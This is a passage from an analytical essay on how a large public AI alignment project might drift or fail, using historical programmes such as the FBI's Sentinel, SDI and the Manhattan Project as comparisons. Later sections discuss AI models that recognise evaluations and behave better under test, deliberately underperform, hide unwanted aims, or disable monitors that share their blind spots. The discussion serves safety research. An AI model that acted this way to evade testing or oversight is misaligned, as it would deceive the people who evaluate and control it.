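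1,548 ÷ 80 ≈ 19 cycles,

or about 39 weeks. The auditors accordingly estimated that Sentinel would be complete in June 2012. The FBI's managers were still planning to finish development in December 2011. Sentinel became available to all users on 1 July 2012.

The FBI also changed its requirements more carefully this time. Starting from the original 1,129, a committee of the bureau's most senior officials approved 90 additions, 172 deletions and 119 modifications, and recorded a reason for each deletion. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Interim Report on the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Implementation of the Sentinel* (2012) described changes on this scale as normal for a system that had taken so long. Its main criticism was that nobody had estimated what most changes would cost or save. The FBI deleted 15 requirements for managing crises because another system,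 ORION, already met them, but then signed a $19 million contract to keep ORION running for eight years.

The final cost therefore looks lower than it was. The FBI put it at $441 million, which was within the budget, but the budget was originally supposed to cover two years of operation as well, at about $30 million a year. Including those two years brings the total to $501 million, 18 percent more than the first estimate, without adjusting for inflation.

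Still, the FBI finished Sentinel cheaply. It had spent $402.5 million when it took over, and by its own accounts it spent about $38.5 million more to finish. The FBI left out of those accounts roughly $30 million for its own employees and $6.2 million for extra hardware. With these included, finishing cost about $75 million, a fifth of Mitre's estimate, although the FBI had dropped some of the functions originally planned.

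In the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Status of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Sentinel Program* (2014), most of the 1,150 employees who answered a survey said Sentinel had helped the FBI do its work. But only 42 percent of those who used the search function said they often got the results they needed. This may be partly because the FBI had deleted 34 search requirements, although it had moved ten of them to a separate search tool.

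Short cycles would help an alignment project in much the same way, because a team that has to show something every two weeks cannot drift for long before somebody notices. They best suit work such as new evaluations or monitoring tools, which a team can demonstrate within weeks. Nobody can divide the whole alignment problem into 3,093 points, as the FBI did with its project, because there is no agreed test of when alignment is solved. By 2010 the FBI also knew what its agents needed, after nearly a decade of expensive failures.

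### How safety research turns into capability research

An alignment project could also drift from making AI systems safe towards making them more powerful, a risk the FBI never faced. This could happen through a series of reasonable steps. Researchers might begin with existing models, but find that the most worrying behaviour appears only in stronger ones. Companies restrict access to those, so the project trains its own. It now needs engineers who are good at training large models, and enough processors for their work. Governments that have paid for a powerful model ask why only researchers may use it, when hospitals, companies and armies could benefit. The engineers then start to improve it for these users.

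Each step is easier to defend because many results serve both purposes. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it partly to make AI systems follow human wishes. It also helped OpenAI turn a language model that was awkward to use into ChatGPT, a very successful commercial product. A manager who approved such work could truthfully call it safety research.

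Small decisions can add up to a large drift. Suppose a laboratory begins by spending all its computing time on safety, and each year moves a tenth of the remaining safety time to work that mainly improves its models. After seven years, safety would have 0.9⁷, or 48 percent, of the computing time. No one would have voted to change the laboratory's purpose, so it would be unclear who had decided to change it.

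### Ambiguous purposes: "CERN for AI"

Some projects would not need to drift, because their founders want both safety and capabilities from the start. Darryl Wright, a participant in a 2023 course on AI governance, noted that it was unclear whether calls for a "CERN for AI" were meant to promote safety or capabilities. The later European proposal is more detailed but has the same ambiguity. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki tell European leaders that the laboratory could win a "multi-trillion euro market share", strengthen security and reduce dependence on foreign technology. They also write that its overarching goal should always be to invent trustworthy AI.

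These aims can coincide. Customers may pay more for a system they can trust, and Reddel and Pataki argue that a public laboratory would avoid some of the competitive pressure on companies. But customers can pay for trustworthiness only when they can recognise it, and alignment is hardest where nobody can check what a system is doing. The plan would also pay participating companies and countries dividends from commercial models, giving them a financial reason to prefer products to research that might delay those products.

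### Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Genesis Mission

Existing government bodies offer some evidence about political pressure. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. He also presented the change as part of the government's plan to use AI for economic growth.

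This was a change of scope, but a poor example of drift towards capability. A minister announced it, and it narrowed the institute's work. The institute kept testing other developers' models instead of building a leading model of its own, and in July 2025 it launched an international fund for alignment research. The case does show how easily a government can change the priorities of a body that has no founding law, and another minister could just as easily make a worse change.

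The Genesis Mission, an American programme to use AI in science, grew much faster. President Trump launched it in the Department of Energy by executive order in November 2025. By July 2026, more than 15 federal agencies had joined, with commitments of more than $5 billion. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists challenges including childhood cancer, the electricity grid, space data, and the design of conventional and nuclear weapons components, but none about alignment.

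This project was always meant to speed up science, so it would be unfair to call it a safety project that lost its way. The White House also announced money along with the new aims, so the expansion was not simply scope creep. The energy secretary cited the number of good proposals as a reason to expand further. That number is evidence of demand, but it doesn't help much in judging whether one programme can manage so many aims.

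The case is useful mainly as a warning about where to put an alignment project. Hammond wanted the Energy Department or the standards agency NIST to run his crash programme, and both now take part in Genesis. An alignment project that shared their computers would have to compete for time on them with cancer research and weapons design, whose benefits are far easier to explain to Congress.

### Whether safety researchers need to build strong models

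Defenders of building advanced models inside the project can reply that safety researchers who don't work with such models will end up studying problems that no longer matter. Some research does require more than access to a finished model. To find out which part of a model's training made it deceptive, a researcher has to change the training and run it again. Reddel and Pataki add that training large models would give staff experience of big projects on difficult hardware that they could not get from reading.

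This is a good argument for letting researchers train models, but a weaker one for trying to lead the field. An experiment on training needs a model strong enough to show the behaviour in question, and this can be well behind the best commercial one. The experiment also doesn't require anyone to sell the model or adapt it for military use. Contact with powerful models is clearly not enough to keep an organisation focused on safety. The leading companies have more of it than anyone, yet Reddel and Pataki, citing an analysis by the research organisation RAND, say these companies invest far more in capability than in safety.

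If findings about one generation of models mostly hold for the next, the project can study models that are a year or two old without competing to build newer ones. If they do not, it has to build models comparable to the companies' latest or persuade the companies to share theirs. Building its own would expose the project to the greatest pressure to drift from its purpose, so a funder who expects findings to become outdated quickly should try hard to secure access to the companies' models before paying for a rival one.

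### Keeping a project to its purpose

The obvious protection is a narrow charter, which could allow the project to train models for experiments but forbid it to sell them or develop applications. The charter should fix the project's purpose but leave its methods open. If the FBI had stuck to its 2001 plan, it would have bought a better interface for an obsolete system. Even under such a charter, managers could describe almost any improvement to a model as a contribution to alignment.

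Computing time is harder to relabel, since a large training run leaves a record of how many processors it used and for how long. A separate computing budget for safety would stop other teams from taking that time. But a minimum for safety does not limit how much computing time a project uses for capability work. If the European laboratory reserved a quarter of its 200,000 processors for fundamental research, it could still use the other 150,000 to build products. A cap on computing time for training new models would do more to prevent drift.

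Managers can also get around such limits by moving costs between categories, as the FBI did when it used operations and maintenance money to buy hardware for Sentinel's launch. To make this harder, the project could require researchers to state, before each large run, which safety question the run would answer and why a smaller model would not be enough. Reviewers could later check whether anyone had tried to answer the question.

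Those reviewers would need enough access to check the work. A team of outside contractors hired to check Sentinel complained that the FBI had kept it from reviewing documents in time. The FBI's chief technology officer replied that the team had everything it needed, and that wider access might disrupt the developers' two-week cycles. An alignment laboratory could more easily justify restricting access, because some of its work would be secret.

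Reviewers also need someone who will act on what they find. The British government went ahead with its health programme soon after its own reviewers judged that the programme was not ready. Mitre's estimate alarmed the FBI so much that it stopped Lockheed Martin's work and changed its whole approach. The funders of an alignment project would need the power to stop a training run, or withhold the next year's computing budget, without the laboratory director's consent.

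MacAskill suggests a different kind of limit in Forethought's work-in-progress note *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*. Most plans for an international project would give it control of all the largest training runs. MacAskill would restrict only large runs that aim at the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to automate AI research or chip design, because he expects such automation to make progress extremely fast. Companies could still develop other advanced AI. Governments would use grants, prizes and advance purchase commitments to encourage AI that helps people cope with rapid change, such as systems for forecasting, policy analysis or negotiating agreements.

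This would remove one source of drift, because the project would have less reason to develop commercial applications if companies remained free to do so. Companies would also have less reason to oppose it. MacAskill admits that covering every dangerous capability may be difficult, and that outsiders might retrain a permitted model to do something forbidden. He thinks governments could enforce the rule without a precise definition, as they do with fraud, because only a handful of developers can afford training runs on this scale. Inspectors could test models at intervals during training or work inside the companies.

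The proposal is less helpful for deciding what the project itself should do. An AI system that can do AI research might speed up work on alignment enormously, and OpenAI plans to build one partly for that reason. The same system could also design more powerful models. MacAskill's rule would allow only the international project to build such systems, so its staff would have the strongest safety argument for working on the capability he considers most dangerous.

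## Goals that cannot yet be specified or tested

Scope can creep only after somebody has fixed it, and the founders of a research project may not know enough to do that. They may be in any of three situations:

1. They know the goal and the method, like a company building its tenth data centre.
2. They know the goal but not the method. The Manhattan Project's physicists did not know which designs would work, but they would recognise an atomic explosion.
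3. They have no agreed definition of the goal, or no test to show whether they have reached it.

A sponsor can manage a search for an unknown method when failed attempts are visible, because it can move the money elsewhere. If the goal has no definition or test, the staff may be unable to tell a failed attempt from a successful one, and the sponsor has nothing to check their reports against. A sponsor's control over a large alignment project would therefore depend on how much of alignment can be defined and tested.

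### Disagreement about what alignment is

*Panic about overhyped AI risk*, a 2023 Vox article by Kaushik and Korda, objects to comparing AI to nuclear weapons because a nuclear weapon is one kind of device with one use, while AI covers everything from social media to medical diagnosis. It also argues against a crash project, because ten thousand researchers would have "ten thousand different ideas" about what AI safety means and how to achieve it. Byrd (2024) quotes this line in *A+AI* and sees some truth in it.

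The objection combines two complaints, that researchers disagree about how to achieve safety and that they disagree about what safety means. The first kind of disagreement is normal when a scientific problem is unsolved. The second is more serious, and it exists. Asterisk's *A Field Guide to AI Safety* reports that AI researchers "disagree profoundly" about the nature of the challenge.

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find that people use "alignment" for three ideals. Task reliability means a system does what its developers want. Developers can measure this from its behaviour on particular tasks. Social judiciousness means a system does not create or worsen harmful trends, such as discrimination, in the setting where people use it. Takeover avoidance means a very capable system does not pursue outcomes people would object to,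 above all by escaping their control.

Work toward one ideal of alignment can set back another. Suppose a laboratory finds a way to stop models from making things up. Users get more reliable answers, and less misinformation spreads. But a researcher worried about AI takeover may object that the laboratory has made the models more competent, and so better able to deceive the people overseeing them, without adding any specific protection. A director who had promised only to "advance alignment" could not say whether the laboratory had succeeded.

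A charter could settle some of this by defining alignment in terms of what developers and users intend. The project would then cover task reliability and much of takeover avoidance, and leave discrimination and misinformation to others. Some people would object to that choice. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues for judging every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, without arbitrary distinctions between traditional and neglected topics, but governments routinely draw such lines.

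No charter can include a test of what an AI system does when nobody is checking it, because any attempt to find out is itself a check.

### The "Manhattan project framing"

The philosophers Friederich and Dung criticise talk of "solving" alignment as if it were building the atomic bomb. They identify five assumptions in this "Manhattan project framing", any of which may be false: alignment is binary, it is a natural kind, it is mainly a technical and scientific problem, people can realistically achieve it, and researchers can clearly operationalise it (turn it into something they can measure).

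Alignment may be a matter of degree rather than binary. A system that follows its users' intentions in all but one task in 10,000 would still fail 100 times a day if it handled a million tasks daily. That might be tolerable for booking travel but not for running a power grid, so somebody would have to decide how much alignment is enough for each use. Success would then be harder to declare, but a project that fell short of its target could still have produced something useful.

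A natural kind is a category that exists whether or not people have a word for it, such as gold. If alignment is not a natural kind, there may be no single thing for a project to discover, and a method that makes a model honest may do nothing to stop it from seeking power. The three ideals that Jha and colleagues describe are some evidence that alignment is not a natural kind, but they are not conclusive, because people can use one word in three ways even if one of those uses refers to a natural kind.

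Treating alignment as a technical problem leaves out the question of whose intentions a system should follow when people disagree. Under MacAskill's plan for a joint AGI project, governments would vote on this. Dung, in *Values in science and AI alignment research*, argues that values also strongly influence alignment experiments, that researchers handle this badly, and that they should state their values openly and invite criticism from the public. That would be difficult for a laboratory working in secret.

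A project might establish that people cannot achieve alignment, at least with current methods. Hammond would count that as a useful result. But the researchers in his crash programme could reach that conclusion only if they could tell an impossible task from one they had not yet managed, which again requires a test.

The forum post *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* argues that talk of “solving” alignment treats both the AI and the human aims it should serve as fixed. If both keep changing, alignment is more like public health than a mathematical proof, and a body responsible for it needs a permanent staff more than a completion date.

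Friederich and Dung worry that the framing may encourage faster development and deployment of AI than is responsible. For example, if a government announces that its project will solve alignment by 2030, companies can plan to release more dangerous systems that year, and the project's leaders will be under pressure to say they are ready. This is a strong reason not to promise a solution by a date, but a much weaker reason not to fund the research, since a laboratory can study how to make AI more reliable without making any of the five assumptions.

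### Starting with what researchers can measure

Supporters of a large project can answer that parts of alignment already have usable tests. Jha and colleagues themselves describe task reliability in terms of "locally measurable" behaviour. They recommend that researchers distinguish alignment as an ideal from the "alignment proxies" they measure in experiments.

Researchers building a tool to catch sabotage by AI agents know their goal and lack only the method. They can test the tool by planting sabotage among an agent's actions and counting how much of it the tool finds. Suppose the tool catches 95 percent of the sabotage and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent actions. If 100 actions in a million are sabotage, it will find 95 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. An engineer who cuts the false alarms to 1,000 without missing more sabotage has clearly made progress.

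The result still depends on whether real sabotage would resemble the planted kind. A system that invented a form of sabotage the researchers had not thought of might evade a tool with a perfect score. Better proxies can narrow the gap between planted and real sabotage, but a project that reported only its scores would hide it.

Byrd does not consider the disagreement among researchers a fatal objection, but he admits that nobody can yet define alignment. He therefore argues that a crash project should begin with a relatively small team, including philosophers, to clarify what the project should do. The project could then grow rapidly, eventually to thousands or tens of thousands of researchers.

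A team of twenty, at the European laboratory's average of 500,000 euros per person a year, would cost 10 million, or about 0.03 percent of the laboratory's planned budget. The team could write a definition, but it could not make other researchers accept it. Once a government has hired thousands of people to work on that definition, few of them will want to hear that it was wrong. The team would also have a lot to clarify, because Byrd's goals for the project include better watermarks for AI-generated material and better detection of faked videos, as well as alignment.

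Most alignment work that an organisation could assign now has a known goal. But a sponsor ultimately wants to know whether people can trust a system more capable than the people checking it, and nobody has a test for that. Earlier programmes suggest what happens when a large budget is spent on a goal that is vague, disputed, distant or impossible to test.

### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to develop a "fifth generation" of computers, which would reason from stores of knowledge and converse in ordinary language. Researchers had no agreed test for either ability. They had a technique, logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. They also aimed to increase the number of these logical steps a machine could perform each second.

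The project's institute, ICOT, built parallel computers that were very fast by this measure, but they could not hold a conversation. They also had little commercial success, partly because ordinary computers had become much faster and cheaper. The project did train many computer scientists, and ICOT gave its software away to researchers. But speed at logic was only a proxy for the real goal, and slowness was not the main reason computers could not converse. Today's conversational systems learned from enormous amounts of text, an approach few experts would have backed in 1982.

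Nobody can blame ICOT for failing to foresee this, but its engineers could improve their chosen number every year without learning from it that their approach was wrong. A central alignment project that judged itself by an honesty benchmark could likewise raise its score steadily while taking the wrong approach.

### The Human Brain Project

In 2013 the European Commission selected the Human Brain Project as one of its flagship research programmes, meant to last a decade. The project's leader, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, wanted to simulate the human brain on a supercomputer. Many neuroscientists thought this premature because too little was known about how brain cells connect and work together. They also disputed the value of a simulation, since it might reproduce the electrical activity of brain tissue without explaining how anyone remembers a face.

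In July 2014, after the project's leaders removed research on cognition from its core, more than a hundred scientists sent the Commission an open letter, and hundreds more added their names. They called the project too narrow, criticised its management, demanded an independent review and threatened to boycott the programme. Some of them had money at stake, because the change affected who would receive funding. But in 2015 a mediation committee under Wolfgang Marquardt, head of the Jülich research centre in Germany, agreed with much of their criticism. It found that the project and the Commission had raised unrealistic expectations, and it recommended new management and the return of research on cognition. The small executive committee through which Markram had run the project lost its power.

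The project ended in 2023 without simulating the whole human brain. It produced detailed brain atlases and EBRAINS, an online platform that gives researchers data, software and computing power. Neuroscientists can use these even if they disagree about how the brain works or thought the original goal was foolish.

The Human Brain Project is the closest precedent for the dispute that Kaushik and Korda predicted. The European Commission could choose and fund a goal, but it could not make neuroscientists think the goal was worthwhile. An alignment project would be in a somewhat better position if it started by providing shared infrastructure, as the Human Brain Project did by its end, because researchers with different ideas of alignment could all use computing power and access to models.

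### The war on cancer

In January 1971, President Nixon called for the kind of concentrated effort against cancer that had split the atom and taken people to the moon. He signed the National Cancer Act that December. Campaigners had called for a cure by 1976, the American bicentennial. Everyone understood the programme's goal, and it could be tested by whether fewer people died of cancer. But biologists did not know how to achieve it, because they did not know what caused most cancers. Sol Spiegelman, a cancer researcher at Columbia University, compared a crash effort to attempting a moon landing without knowing Newton's laws of gravity.

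The National Cancer Institute spent heavily on a search for viruses that cause cancer in people. In 1976, the year of the hoped-for cure, a team led by Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus published evidence that a cancer gene in a chicken virus had come from the chicken's own normal cells. This helped turn the field towards damage in the body's own genes. Virus research had led to the discovery, so the money was not simply wasted, but the discovery only began to explain cancer and was nowhere near a cure. The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer kept rising until the early 1990s and has since fallen a good deal, partly because fewer people smoke.

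The programme did much better as a permanent research effort than as a project with a deadline. Missing the deadline did not leave patients worse off in 1977, but an alignment method that arrived late might be useless. An alignment project would also have no measure like the death rate for judging whether it had succeeded in time.

### Parnas and the Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists for a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", would have used weapons in space and on the ground to shoot down missiles in flight. Software would have had to detect an attack, track the missiles, tell warheads from decoys and assign weapons to them.

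David Parnas, a software engineer who had long worked on programs for military aircraft, joined a government panel on this software in 1985 and resigned within weeks. He had never objected to defence research in general. He left, he explained in *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), because nobody could build a system that people could trust, and he thought the public was being misled. Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, bases the argument on six premises:

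1. Nobody can know before the battle how the enemy's missiles and decoys will behave.
2. The enemy will disable parts of the computer network, and nobody can predict which.
3. Nobody can test the system under realistic conditions before a war.
4. The battle will be too short for programmers to correct mistakes.
5. The computers must meet strict deadlines, with a workload nobody can predict.
6. The software will be larger than any before it and will connect many systems whose makers keep changing them.

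Parnas draws a consequence from each. Programs that aim weapons contain assumptions about their targets, so ignorance of the targets leads to subtle and fatal errors. Programs can survive the loss of components, but he had seen this work only where failures were rare, predictable and independent, and where the system had spare capacity and could tolerate delays. No large program had ever entered service without realistic tests. Even after ground and flight tests, errors in aircraft software appeared in battle, and programmers corrected them in the field. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter. Engineers usually guarantee that a program will meet its deadlines by planning for the heaviest possible load, which here was unknown. Software had always become harder to build as it grew and as more of its parts changed independently.

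He concluded that the system might work, but that nobody could have good reason to believe it would. He repeated this to a congressional committee that December, as Gordon (1985) reported in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*.

He also argued that careful engineering methods reduced errors without eliminating them. A project in which he demonstrated such methods to the Navy began in the late 1970s and was planned to last two to four years, but it was still going in 1985. Mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification covered only programs of fewer than 500 lines. Proofs for programs of any length would not have helped either, because nobody could write a specification known to be right. He trusted the AI of the time least, because its developers kept adding rules by trial and error until nobody could predict what the program would do.

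### The defenders' replies

Some of his colleagues told the press that he had judged an undeveloped idea too quickly. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel* reports them saying that the panel existed to find problems and try to solve them. This is a fair defence of doing research, but it does not address the argument that research could never provide the missing test.

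The AI pioneer John McCarthy disputed the claim of impossibility in *Computing for SDI* (1985), a draft reply to Parnas and other critics. He argued that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. In a letter three days later, McCarthy (1985) accused the critics of speaking beyond their competence to support a political cause. He was right that no such law exists, and the limit of 500 lines has not lasted. In 2009 an Australian team completed a computer-checked proof for seL4, an operating system core with several thousand lines of code. But Parnas's main objection to proofs was the lack of a trustworthy specification, and being able to verify longer programs does not provide one.

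The best reply came from the panel he had left, the Eastport Study Group. Its *Summer Study 1985* (1985) conceded that nobody could test the whole defence short of a war, but pointed out that the same was true of America's nuclear missile force, which planners trusted for two reasons. The missiles work independently, so if one type hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, about 80 percent of that type should do so in a war. The country also has several kinds of nuclear force, so no single countermeasure can defeat them all.

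The Eastport Study Group therefore wanted a defence made of loosely connected parts. It calculated that tight coordination, such as preventing two weapons from firing at the same target, would improve performance by only about 20 percent while making the system far harder to test. If the parts were loosely connected, engineers could test small parts and infer how the whole would perform. They could also run large numbers of simulated battles, and feed simulated attacks into the real system after deployment. The group also asked less of the defence than Reagan had, since early versions only needed to leave Soviet planners unsure that an attack would succeed.

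How far this answers Parnas depends on whether the parts would fail independently. Suppose a defence has three layers, each of which stops 80 percent of the warheads that reach it. If the layers fail independently, 0.8 percent of the warheads (0.2³) get through, or 80 out of 10,000. If there is also a one in twenty chance that a shared error disables all three layers, there is the same chance that all 10,000 get through. Testing the layers separately might never reveal the error.

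The dispute was never settled, because the government never built the system and closed the programme under that name in 1993. Parnas had also rejected the fallback argument that the programme deserved money because it would produce good research even if it never produced a defence. He considered military funding an inefficient way to pay for computer science. Supporters of an alignment project may be tempted to make the same argument, which is more convincing in their case because partial results would be useful in AI systems that companies already sell.

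### Parnas's premises applied to advanced AI

Two of the premises are mostly false of AI as companies use it today. Developers can withdraw a model, correct it and release it again, a chance for repairs that missile defence would have lacked. They can also make an AI agent wait for a person's approval before it does anything important, which is slower and more expensive but removes the strict deadline. Both answers weaken as agents do more work, faster and with less supervision, and they fail completely for a system that could prevent people from switching it off.

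The premise about damage to the network applies even without physical attacks on data centres. The safeguards around a capable system are also a network, made up of monitoring programs, access controls and human reviewers, and a misaligned system might disable some of them. The Eastport Study Group's remedy of independent parts is hard to apply here, because copies of one model have the same learned weights and probably the same flaws. If the monitor is another copy, it may overlook what the first copy does wrong. Developers can use different models as monitors, though models trained on similar data may still share blind spots.

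Parnas's first premise, about unknown targets, applies to AI in a changed form. Developers cannot list the situations that a general-purpose system will meet. In missile defence the unknowns came from an enemy, whereas most of an AI system's users want it to work. But in the scenarios that worry researchers most, the system itself is the enemy. Jha and colleagues explain the fear that a system with unwanted aims would have reason to hide them until people could no longer interfere.

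The premise about size and constant change holds easily. Companies retrain their models often and connect them to software that other people maintain. A safety argument for one version may not apply to the next, and nobody can read a model's weights the way engineers read a program. Training a model is also trial and error on an enormous scale, and Parnas distrusted programs developed that way.

The remaining premise, that alignment cannot yet be tested realistically, is false for everyday work, because millions of people use AI models and report what goes wrong, but true for the rare cases with the highest stakes. To learn whether a system would seize control of a company's computers if it could, researchers would have to give it either a real opportunity, which is too dangerous, or a fake one, which the system might recognise.

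### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, unlike a missile, which flies the same way whether or not engineers are watching. In 2025 the evaluation group Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. The training worked well but not perfectly, and the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers changed how aware the models were of being tested, the models took fewer covert actions if they thought they were in a test and more if they did not.

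Anthropic found something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same year. When its researchers suppressed patterns inside the model that seemed to represent being tested, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. It still did not behave terribly, so its good behavior did not depend entirely on recognizing a test. A model can also hide its abilities. Jha and colleagues note that greater awareness of its situation may help a model underperform deliberately during evaluations.

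A hypothetical example shows how badly this could mislead a project. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and misbehaves 5 percent of the time otherwise. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, researchers will measure misbehaviour in 1 percent of them (5 percent of the remaining 20 percent). If the next model behaves the same way but recognises 98 percent of tests, they will measure 0.1 percent. The measured rate will have fallen tenfold, although the new model is no safer for users.

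A model that recognises tests also undermines the usual way of deciding that software is ready. According to Parnas, companies release a program when the rate at which testers find new errors falls to a level that managers accept. With such a model, the rate can fall because the model has become better at recognising tests.

As partial remedies, researchers can build tests from records of real work, suppress a model's awareness of being tested, as Anthropic did, or monitor real use and investigate what they find. A model that can never rule out a test might behave well when the temptation is small. This is less likely to work for the opportunities that matter most, such as permanent control of the computers it runs on, because they are also the hardest to fake convincingly.

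Researchers can measure how realistic a test is by showing a model a mixture of tests and real tasks and asking it which are which. If the model does no better than guessing, the tests are realistic enough to fool it. Needham and colleagues tried this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), and the best models did far better than guessing, though not as well as people. Making tests that models cannot pick out would be a good first task for the small team that Byrd proposes, because it has a clear goal and every other measurement depends on it. However, the team could not simply trust a model's answers, since a model with something to hide might pretend that it could not tell tests from real tasks.

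## Committing to one approach or funding several

If the leaders of an alignment project can't yet tell which methods are good, they still have to decide how to divide the money. Critics of central funding expect a single body to pick a favourite method early and give the others little money. Its leaders have their own theories, researchers notice which proposals win grants, and after a few years hardly anyone is left who could work on something else. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which built its computers around logic programming, followed a somewhat similar course. When there are many funders, a method that one rejects can still get money from another.

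A large central budget could also let a funder try several approaches to the same problem instead of committing to one, expecting most of them to fail. A funder who can afford only one serious attempt has to choose. Companies in a race are unlikely to fund several approaches, because each wants the method that works soonest.

### Nelson's fighter aircraft

The economic case for deliberate duplication began in the 1950s, when economists at the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force, criticized the Air Force for running its research too centrally. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) recounts that they objected to planners specifying a whole weapon system before anyone had started to develop it. One of these economists, Richard Nelson, proposed starting several designs and dropping the weaker ones as estimates improved. In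 *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he considered this most useful when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the finished system.

Nelson published a numerical example in 1961, which Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, works through again. The Air Force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40 percent chance of revealing a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor and takes another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected cost in millions of dollars is

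10 + (0.4 × 50) + (0.6 × 100) = 90,

and the expected time is 58 months. With two prototypes, the chance that both designs are poor is only 36 percent, so the expected cost is

20 + (0.64 × 50) + (0.36 × 100) = 88,

and the expected time falls to 50.8 months. The second prototype more than pays for itself. A third would raise the expected cost to $90.8 million but save another 4.3 months. If each month of delay costs the Air Force $1 million, three prototypes are best.

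Scherer objects that Nelson ignored trying designs one after another. The Air Force could build a second prototype only if the first was poor, and a third only if the second was poor too. This would cost $80.4 million on average, less than any of the parallel plans, but would take 65.7 months. It is the better choice only if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars. Parallel research is therefore mainly a way to finish sooner, which matters more for an alignment project than for most projects.

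The number of approaches worth funding depends on how likely each is to succeed. The RAND economists saw little benefit in more than three or four. Scherer calculated that it can be worth funding far more when each attempt is unlikely to succeed. If each has a 5 percent chance and the funder wants a 95 percent chance of at least one success within six rounds, the cheapest plan starts with six attempts and increases the number each round, up to 17 in the last. The full plan has 60 attempts, but the funder can stop at the first success. Scherer also found that spreading the attempts over two rounds was much more profitable than making them all at once, but further rounds added little.

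### Competing ways to make bomb material

The Manhattan Project is the standard example of parallel research. A uranium bomb needs uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. The alternative was plutonium, which engineers would have to make in nuclear reactors that did not yet exist. In October 1942 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, asked scientists how accurately they could estimate the amount of material a bomb would need. They said their estimate was accurate to within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who has to prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

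Experts kept changing their minds about the best method. In July 1941 a British committee recommended gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through a fine membrane. According to the US Department of Energy's official history (2010), the British dismissed four other methods: plutonium, the centrifuge, thermal diffusion and electromagnetic separation. All but the centrifuge later contributed to the bombs the United States dropped on Japan.

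In May 1942 an American committee compared gaseous diffusion, the centrifuge, electromagnetic separation and plutonium. It could not tell which was most promising, so it recommended pursuing all four. Its chairman, James Conant, warned that to discard any of them might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". Later that year the project's scientific committee considered relying solely on the electromagnetic method, which the physicist Ernest Lawrence was developing at Berkeley, until Conant dissuaded it. Within weeks of the final decisions that November, a review panel ranked gaseous diffusion first and wanted only a small electromagnetic plant. If any of these groups had controlled all the money and acted on its first preference, the project would have depended on one unproven process.

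The Manhattan Project eventually dropped one of the methods it had funded, the centrifuge. According to the Department of Energy, the project's leaders cut it back to limited research in November 1942 after repeated mechanical failures, and Groves ended the work in January 1944. Scherer points out that the centrifuge later became the preferred method of poorer countries. Groves was probably still right to drop it, because he needed a method that would work before the war ended.

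By the spring of 1944 the uranium plants were behind schedule, and none had enriched uranium enough for a bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, then suggested using thermal diffusion to enrich uranium slightly before it went to the other plants. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of an experimental Navy plant. By April 1945 uranium was passing through thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then electromagnetic separation. Lenfle thinks this combination very probably saved the uranium bomb. Engineers could feed the output of one process into the next without redesigning either, because all three produced the same material at different levels of enrichment.

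This episode supports both sides of the argument about central funding. Only a central manager with Groves's authority could have rearranged the plants so quickly. But the central project had passed over thermal diffusion, and the method was available in 1944 only because the Navy had kept funding it independently.

### Two bomb designs and the reorganisation of Los Alamos

Los Alamos also worked on more than one bomb design. In the gun design, an explosive charge fires one piece of uranium or plutonium into another. In the implosion design, explosives on all sides squeeze a plutonium core. The laboratory's leaders preferred the gun, which they expected to work with either material. They assigned a small group to implosion as a backup, and an even smaller one to a fusion bomb they did not expect to finish during the war.

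In April 1944 Los Alamos received its first reactor-made plutonium, whose atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples. In a gun-type bomb, the two pieces of plutonium would have begun to react and melted before they met. The laboratory stopped work on the plutonium gun on 17 July. That left implosion, which the Department of Energy describes as a "long shot" at the time. Without the group working on implosion as a backup, the project would soon have been producing large amounts of plutonium with no bomb design that could use it.

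Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion in two weeks, with one division to design and test the bomb and another to develop the explosives. In case the measurements were wrong, he had staff close down the gun work so that, if they restarted it within the next month, they would lose no more than a month. Los Alamos held a weekly colloquium where scientists heard about one another's work, which probably made it easier to move them between groups, although Groves thought it mainly helped morale. The laboratory settled on the implosion design only in February or March 1945, a few months before the test.

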